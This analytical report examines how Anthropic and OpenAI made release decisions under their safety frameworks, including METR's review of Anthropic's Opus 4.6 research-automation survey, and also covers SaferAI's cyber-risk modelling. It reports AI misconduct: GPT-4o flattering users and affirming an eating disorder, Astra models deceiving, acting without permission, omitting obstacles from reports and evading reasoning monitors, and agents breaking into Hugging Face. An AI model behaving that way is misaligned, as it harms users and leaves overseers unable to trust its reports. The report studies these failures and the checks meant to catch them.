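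These conditions rule out simply copying a careless rival, but they allow a gradual decline in standards, because each adjustment could add only a little to a risk that earlier releases had already raised. A company that always keeps its standards slightly above those of its worst competitor will lower them whenever that competitor does. On the other hand, if a dangerous tool is freely available, making everyone else's version harder to use burdens honest users and protects hardly anybody.

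Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception in a footnote, so its promise was always less independent of competitors than its later description suggests. Google DeepMind also stated in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones.

Anthropic now has extra rules for such arguments. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare itself with competitors, explain how that affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. Readers would then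 know the total risk, which was missing from the example of the 25 releases, as well as the increase.

Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its competitors' behaviour. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't match their protection. This is a sensible response to a collective-action problem, because each company that makes such promises gives the others a reason to be careful. However, Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply. Companies keep many of their safety measures and nearly all their unreleased models secret, so the promises may rarely take effect.

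Marginal analysis also treats the behaviour of other companies as given. Yet Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. If so, a company that releases a model because its rivals have released theirs also helps set the baseline those rivals will use next.

### Whether vague commitments are a way to learn

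Defenders of the policies argue that nobody knew in 2023 how to manage catastrophic risks from AI, so companies were right to make rough commitments and improve them. Anthropic's experience partly supports this argument, because several of the more precise early rules in its policy worked badly.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, but the company found that this led staff to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. The policy also required a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms) between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic later concluded that its testing methods could not support confident predictions about such a margin. It also decided that an early threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive independently, did not call for the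 stronger safeguards the policy had originally required. The company had to try applying these rules before it could correct them. In Anthropic (2026), a public record of the policy's versions, the company also describes times when it failed to follow the letter of its rules, including a set of tests it finished three days late.

It is hard to tell whether a company has changed its policy because it learned something or because the change was convenient. Some changes have made Anthropic's policy stricter. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024, and in 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review. Other changes have made the policy easier to satisfy. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its third level of security, ASL-3, to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few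 employees who might be capable of it. That may well be correct, but Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 eight days later. Outsiders would have more reason to trust such a change if the company had made it before it had a model awaiting release.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older, safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a defined numerical risk tolerance.

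SaferAI's scores also depend on value judgements, since someone had to decide which practices to include and how much each should count. A low score means that a policy lacks practices that are normal in fields such as aviation, not that the company's models are dangerous. A numerical tolerance would not make a policy value-free either, because a company that announced it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe each year would still have chosen the number. But the public could compare that number with the risk it accepts from nuclear plants, and object if the company later changed the limit.

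The researchers also calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already found in the 12 policies. So the companies could learn a lot from each other, but they would have to look elsewhere for an example of how to state a risk tolerance in numbers.

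## Claude Opus 4.6, a staff survey and an outside review

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior researcher at the company. Its policy at the time required extra precautions for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher", a threshold it called AI R&D-4 (R&D is research and development). Anthropic worried that such a model might speed up AI research so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up, and that a model able to work so independently would be more dangerous if it had harmful goals.

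One team tested the model and wrote a report, which a second team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

### The tests and the survey

Anthropic had designed its tests to identify models that clearly could not replace a researcher, so a model that passed might still be unable to. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and safety, Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. For example, it made a program for training a small language model run 34 times as fast, well above the pass mark of 4 times. On a set of scaled-down research tasks it scored 0.61, just above the pass mark of 0.60. It failed a few tests, including the harder part of one that involved writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

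Anthropic decided that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably stop using them. This is logical because a pass never proved that a model could replace a researcher. But it means the tests could only reassure the company. If the model had failed, Anthropic would have concluded that its existing safeguards were sufficient, but when it passed, the company looked for other evidence.

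The other evidence was mainly a survey of 16 of Anthropic's technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume improvements in the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through long tasks.

Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not ruled it out, because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

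Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It wrote only that it would expect many, from most or all areas of its research. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people in more ordinary roles. Heavy users know best what a model can do, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged both points, and neither kind of sample is obviously right.

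The staff's other answers help explain the verdict. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, but respondents also reported that it struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that the case for this conclusion was weaker than for any earlier model, that it was in a "gray zone", and that near-future models would probably cross the threshold.

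If Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was above the threshold, little would have changed at first. The policy required such a model to have ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that it would not have to rely on a subjective judgement about the threshold.

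However, the survey also supported a broader claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, such as energy or cyberwarfare. It did not put a number on "very low", and said its staff had not agreed on how likely such a catastrophe would be even with far more capable models.

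### METR's review

The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed this argument with Anthropic's cooperation. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

One problem was that the lowest probability staff could select was "<50%", as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic would have counted no positive answers.

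METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the replies. Its title included the safety level at issue, and staff learned from the introduction that the survey was a main input into ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could easily have guessed which answer their employer expected.

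The follow-up conversations may have added to this bias. Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, but nobody checked, so the follow-ups could lower the number of positive answers but not raise it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wondered whether Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes. METR saw no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it read only summaries of the conversations.

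METR also found an outright error. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person's reply as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and that one had not directly answered the question. It expected Anthropic to correct the published report.

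METR's other main objections would apply even to a perfect survey. The more important one is that AI could make research dangerously fast without fully automating it. Suppose researchers spend a tenth of their time choosing what to study and the rest writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast (ignoring limits such as computing power), although people would still choose what to study. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that automate it. The company did track its rate of progress and thought it had been fairly steady over the previous year, but had low confidence in that estimate.

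Later events made this objection look stronger. By August, according to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" instead of "very low". In November it announced that it had met its newer threshold, which concerns the speed of progress. These changes suggest that full automation was the wrong thing to watch for, though they don't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous in February.

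METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this was probably true but said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate.

Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of research. The lack of such reports is good evidence about the model's abilities, since many customers would have had a strong reason to use it that way if they could. In a separate review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) similarly said that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. But Anthropic did not have evidence from public use when it released the model. No company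 can use such evidence to justify a release in advance, and if a model is dangerous, the public may discover it by being harmed.

### Errors of method and choices about evidence

A better survey would fix several of these problems. Anthropic could count the answers correctly, use a neutral title, and follow up with everyone or a random sample. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting staff enter any percentage. All of these changes would make the survey a more accurate record of what staff believed, so people with quite different views about AI could accept them.

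METR also recommended a larger sample. If Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and none had said yes, it could have been 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of its technical staff would say yes. With 300 people, the figure would be about 1%. Surveys of that size are feasible. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

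But a larger survey would not help if the staff were wrong. METR's earlier controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that they could predict what a model they had barely used might do with better tools, so it recommended other kinds of evidence, such as how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much the company was spending on different parts of its research.

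Suppose Anthropic had made every improvement, and 300 well-informed employees had put the chance at 5% on average. Someone would still have to decide whether 5% was low enough to treat the ability as ruled out. thezvi argued that even a 10% chance should have triggered the stronger safeguards, because ruling something out is different from thinking it unlikely. By the formula used earlier for releasing a model, a cut-off of 50% makes sense only if wrongly omitting the safeguards is no worse than applying them unnecessarily. A cut-off of 10% implies that it is nine times as bad. Anthropic never said it considered the two mistakes equally bad, and it also took staff's written comments into account. But 50% was the only probability in its question, and it gave no other figure.

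The dispute about acceleration is partly factual and partly a matter of values. Researchers could study how much faster a laboratory works when AI runs its experiments. The point at which research becomes too fast depends on how much disruption a society should have to accept and how much it would lose by slowing useful research.

METR also had to make judgements. It classed an objection as "critical" only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and it found none. It classed its objection to the "<50%" option as "significant" and its objections to the follow-ups, framing and sample size as "minor". METR added that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have classed some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. So the same flaw in a survey can get a milder grade when other evidence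 supports the conclusion. That is reasonable in a review of how risky Opus 4.6 was, but it makes the grades a poor guide to how well the same method would work on the next model.

### The burden of proof in 2025 and 2026

A rule about the burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence does not settle a question. Two assessors might agree there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company must then add safeguards if the rule requires them unless it has shown that the model is below the threshold, but not if the rule requires them only when it has shown that the model is above it. The choice between the rules depends on who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, the company and its users or the people a dangerous model might harm.

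In May 2025, Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing that Claude Opus 4 was safe. The threshold concerned helping people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. One piece of evidence was a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, reports that participants with the model's help scored 63% on average and those without it scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic's limit was a ratio of 2.8.

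The result was below the limit, but each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had not determined that the model had crossed it, but applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger safeguards if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below a threshold.

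The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. These would sometimes block legitimate scientific questions and would use extra computing power. But caution was a much easier choice because Anthropic expected these drawbacks to be moderate and could remove the safeguards if further tests showed that they were unnecessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also explains that the company wanted to practise using the safeguards before a model definitely needed them.

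In February 2026, Anthropic was again unsure, but it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold. This decision is hard to reconcile with the rule it had followed in 2025, because the company wrote that the "margin to the threshold is unclear" and so had not shown that the model was far enough below it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, called the decision "crazy" and contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original policy.

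Anthropic says in its defence that it took much the same precautions as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold. It compared its decision to publish the sabotage report with its caution over Opus 4, and the comparison is fair as far as the safeguards go. thezvi severely criticised the process but thought releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 was correct.

The burden of proof shifted more clearly in the Risk Report. Anthropic treated the lack of evidence that Opus 4.6 could automate research as enough to call the risk very low, and did not argue separately that its safeguards would contain a model that could. Under the 2025 standard, if staff merely thought the ability less likely than not, the company would have had a reason to keep investigating. METR applied that stricter standard when it complained that the evidence was "inadequate to establish" the conclusion.

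### What an outside reviewer adds

Most of METR's criticisms depended on unpublished material. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. The published documents showed that five people gave different answers at first, but not that one of them never retracted their answer or that "<50%" was the lowest option. In this respect METR's review made the assessment more objective, because it found a false statement and let readers see how weak the main evidence was.

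METR's review did not give the assessment procedural objectivity, because METR did not repeat the survey and reached the same verdict as Anthropic mostly from different evidence. Their agreement is reassuring, but it would be more so if both had first defined "very low" as a number. METR also assessed only how large the risk was, so its agreement does not mean that the risk was acceptable.

Anthropic could have kept readers from learning any of this, because its agreement with METR allowed it to remove sensitive information from the review and to veto publication. It did neither. Still, a veto can mislead the public even if companies use it only occasionally. If evaluators wrote five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and companies blocked four of the critical ones, readers would see five favourable reviews and one critical one, and might conclude that the industry was doing well.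 Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

METR wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive information, and it has since come closer to this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not withheld any other information important to its conclusions.

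Reviewers also need time. METR spent about seven weeks reviewing the Risk Report, but it started after Anthropic had released the model. Evaluators who test models before release usually get much less. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, according to thezvi. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

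Reviewers' ties to AI companies are another concern. METR said that it takes no payment from the companies or their employees, but that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies, and it shares a building with some of their employees. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees'. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. Accenture would probably see more than METR did, but it also has more to lose from an unfavourable finding.

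Complete independence may be impossible at present. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A public body could still choose and pay the evaluators, which would remove the company's control over who gets the work.

Outside review in the United States still depends largely on the companies' consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded a review of the August Risk Report but did not (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR reviewed part of the August report anyway. In September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Its main commitments include internal controls, a team to check them and outside evaluation (Crowell &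 Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. An auditor with full access could have caught Anthropic's miscounted answer under almost any standard, but could object to a survey whose lowest option is "<50%" only if the standard specified how unlikely an ability must be before a company may treat it as ruled out.

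## Two release decisions at OpenAI, in 2025 and 2026

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on its staff's opinions because its tests no longer provided much evidence. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had trusted its tests of a ChatGPT update, which looked good, over the misgivings of some of its staff. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a more capable model because of its results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend.

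### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about being dizzy with hunger. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

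The problem began in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

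Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what staff call "vibe checks", were less sure. Some said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

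OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

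By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and invented facts can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress.

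### What the users' approval and the testers' doubts were worth

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model trained to get high ratings will tend to score well on such a test, whether or not it is good for people.

An average can also hide rare harms. Suppose flattery seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 50,000 people would include about five such users, and if they enjoyed the flattery, their ratings would make the update look better. Among 500 million users, 50,000 would be seriously harmed.

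The value of the testers' doubts depends on how often such doubts are right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 31%. Good A/B results should hardly lower that probability if flattering models get them as often as sound ones do. The formula used earlier for releasing a model then implies that OpenAI should go ahead only if releasing a faulty update is less than about 2.25 times as bad as delaying a sound one. Few people would put the ratio that low, since a short delay to a personality update does very little harm.

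But if the testers also felt uneasy about 60% of sound updates, the probability of a fault would be only about 13%, and the case for waiting would be weaker. OpenAI had released four earlier major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, but its account does not include how often testers had doubts about them or how often those doubts were right. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was unreasonable at the time or only looks so in hindsight.

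### Whether this was just a measurement failure

On another reading, values had nothing to do with it. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* likewise attributes the problem to lapses in quality control. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so nobody at the company needed persuading that it was bad. If a test had counted flattering replies and found many more than before, OpenAI would probably have stopped the launch without an ethical debate.

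OpenAI researchers have since developed a better way to find such faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that takes real conversations with an older model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. The researchers tried it on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a problem became significantly more or less common between models, the method correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

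The measurement failure explains most of what happened in April 2025, including why OpenAI didn't know what it was releasing. But OpenAI had also already decided which faults deserved a test that could block a release, and had given misuse priority over flattery. That priority was partly a factual mistake, because the company had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But deciding which faults can block a release also involves a judgement about which harms matter most.

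The A/B test also relied, like the American consumer price index, on the assumption that what people prefer is better for them. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial could show whether users still liked the model after six months, but not how far a chatbot should go along with someone who is happier when it agrees with them.

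Even with a perfect count of flattering replies, someone would have to make a similar choice about when encouragement becomes flattery and how much flattery is too much. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that a single default personality can't suit every preference. These choices are value judgements, but there is little sign that disagreement about them caused the bad release. The incident is therefore better evidence that companies can measure the wrong thing than that they knowingly put popularity before users' welfare.

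### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

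In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits.

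Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, an old model abandons 100 and takes an unauthorised action in 5, while a new one abandons 40 and takes an unauthorised action in 15. The new model is better only if one unauthorised action is less than six times as bad as one abandoned task. That might be true when the model is formatting slides, but probably not when it has access to a hospital's records. Better training might reduce both faults, and OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep training the same underlying model. Until that succeeded, it had to choose between a more useful model and a more trustworthy one.

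The decision looks expensive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that it came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, and on the day Anthropic launched a rival model. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be cautious. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Another release that went wrong could have hurt the company more than a delay, so the decision alone does not show how much weight OpenAI gave to other people's safety.

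Press reports quoted Jain on the reasons for the decision but did not name the people who made it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions about the catastrophic risks covered by the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI had also made its standard stricter. It explained in September that it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident, and it introduced an alignment evaluation that can stop a model before staff start using it. So OpenAI may have failed GPT-6.1 Astra for flaws it would have accepted in a model a year earlier.

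After OpenAI changed its rules in May 2025, the same evidence could lead to a different verdict. Under the old practice, OpenAI used tests for deception mainly to track progress, so GPT-6.1 Astra's results might not have stopped its release. Under the new rules, the testers' doubts about GPT-4o could have stopped that update. GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case than GPT-4o because the formal tests had found the problem. OpenAI therefore did not have to keep the harder part of its 2025 promise, which was to act on testers' impressions when the measurements look good.

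### Stricter requirements and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When staff use a model internally, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

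OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are under control. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

OpenAI no longer relies on test scores alone. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that the company combines them with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and audits in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. This is reasonable because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Unexpectedly, in one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

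Using more kinds of evidence should make another failure like the one with GPT-4o less likely, but it also makes the verdict harder to reproduce. Two assessors can easily agree on whether a score is above a published pass mark, but they may reach different conclusions when they weigh a good test score against a worrying incident in internal use.

Caution also slows OpenAI down, which may help its competitors. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited this competitive disadvantage as a reason for common industry standards. Such standards would ease the choice between speed and confidence by letting a company wait for better evidence without falling behind.

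OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model on sale, in most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

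Leaving out obstacles sounds similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the public about the problem and is investigating its cause. OpenAI also tightened GPT-6.2's limits on cybersecurity, which made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted work in that field. So OpenAI gave up some usefulness to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, while accepting a model that was in one respect less open with its users.

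That may be consistent with the September decision. Suppose GPT-6 Astra misreports its work in 2% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra in 6% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 3%. With a limit of 4%, OpenAI would have applied the same standard to all three. But if both newer models misreport their work in 3% of tasks, and OpenAI's limit was 2.5% in September and 4% in November, it would have relaxed its standard to release a product. OpenAI's public statements about the models fit either possibility, because its explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra included neither failure rates nor a limit.

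Outsiders could tell these possibilities apart if OpenAI published the results for both the shelved model and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the limit it applied to each. The four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November may learn more than the public, although thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their first assessments focus on training and internal use, not on past release decisions.

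## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks in numbers

OpenAI did not state its limit. Suppose a company instead estimated the harm its model would cause in a year and compared that figure with a fixed maximum. Anyone with the same data could then check the result, and the assessor would seem to need only to do arithmetic.

SaferAI, the non-profit that criticised companies for lacking a numerical risk tolerance, has tried to produce numerical estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each kind has its own "risk model", which here means a set of linked estimates, not an AI system.

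### How the method works

The basic formula for expected loss multiplies the number of attempted attacks, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim €200,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × €200,000, or €4 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to €6 million a year, and the model's marginal risk is the difference, €2 million a year.

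The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. One set of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 combinations. The researchers settled on nine scenarios, which range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on defence companies.
2. Break each attack into the steps it needs. If there are three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 20%, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time.
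3. Estimate each number for a world without AI, using past incidents and published statistics, and have a cybersecurity specialist review the results.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that seem relevant to the steps. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty would change each number. If they think it would raise the second success rate from 20% to 30%, the attack succeeds 3% of the time.
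6. Combine the answers. A computer picks a value for every number at random from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times.

The result is a distribution of possible losses. It could support a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". A regulator could then compare that estimate with a limit.

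### What the experts estimated

Step 5 relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements when data are scarce. The nuclear industry uses it too. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom.

Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and separately revised their answers. This took so much time that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios, and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

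In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher if attackers used the best AI of autumn 2025 than if they used none. The biggest proportional increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. But the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of the share of all kinds of cyberattack that AI makes worse.

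In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. The second is that these experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the risk is no lower.

For example, suppose an attack most likely costs €200,000 but could cost anything from €100,000 to €2 million. The researchers calculate the average of such a range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, which gives about €483,000. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between €100,000 and €300,000, the average falls to €200,000. The expected loss more than halves, even though the most likely cost is still €200,000.

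The human and simulated experts both estimated the risk in the ransom scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and about more capable AI. Some doubted that being good at programming would make an AI model any better at negotiating a ransom. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose guesses are far from everyone else's have reason to be less certain and give wider ranges. Some did this fairly consistently and others hardly at all (the correlations ranged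 from 0.08 to 0.8).

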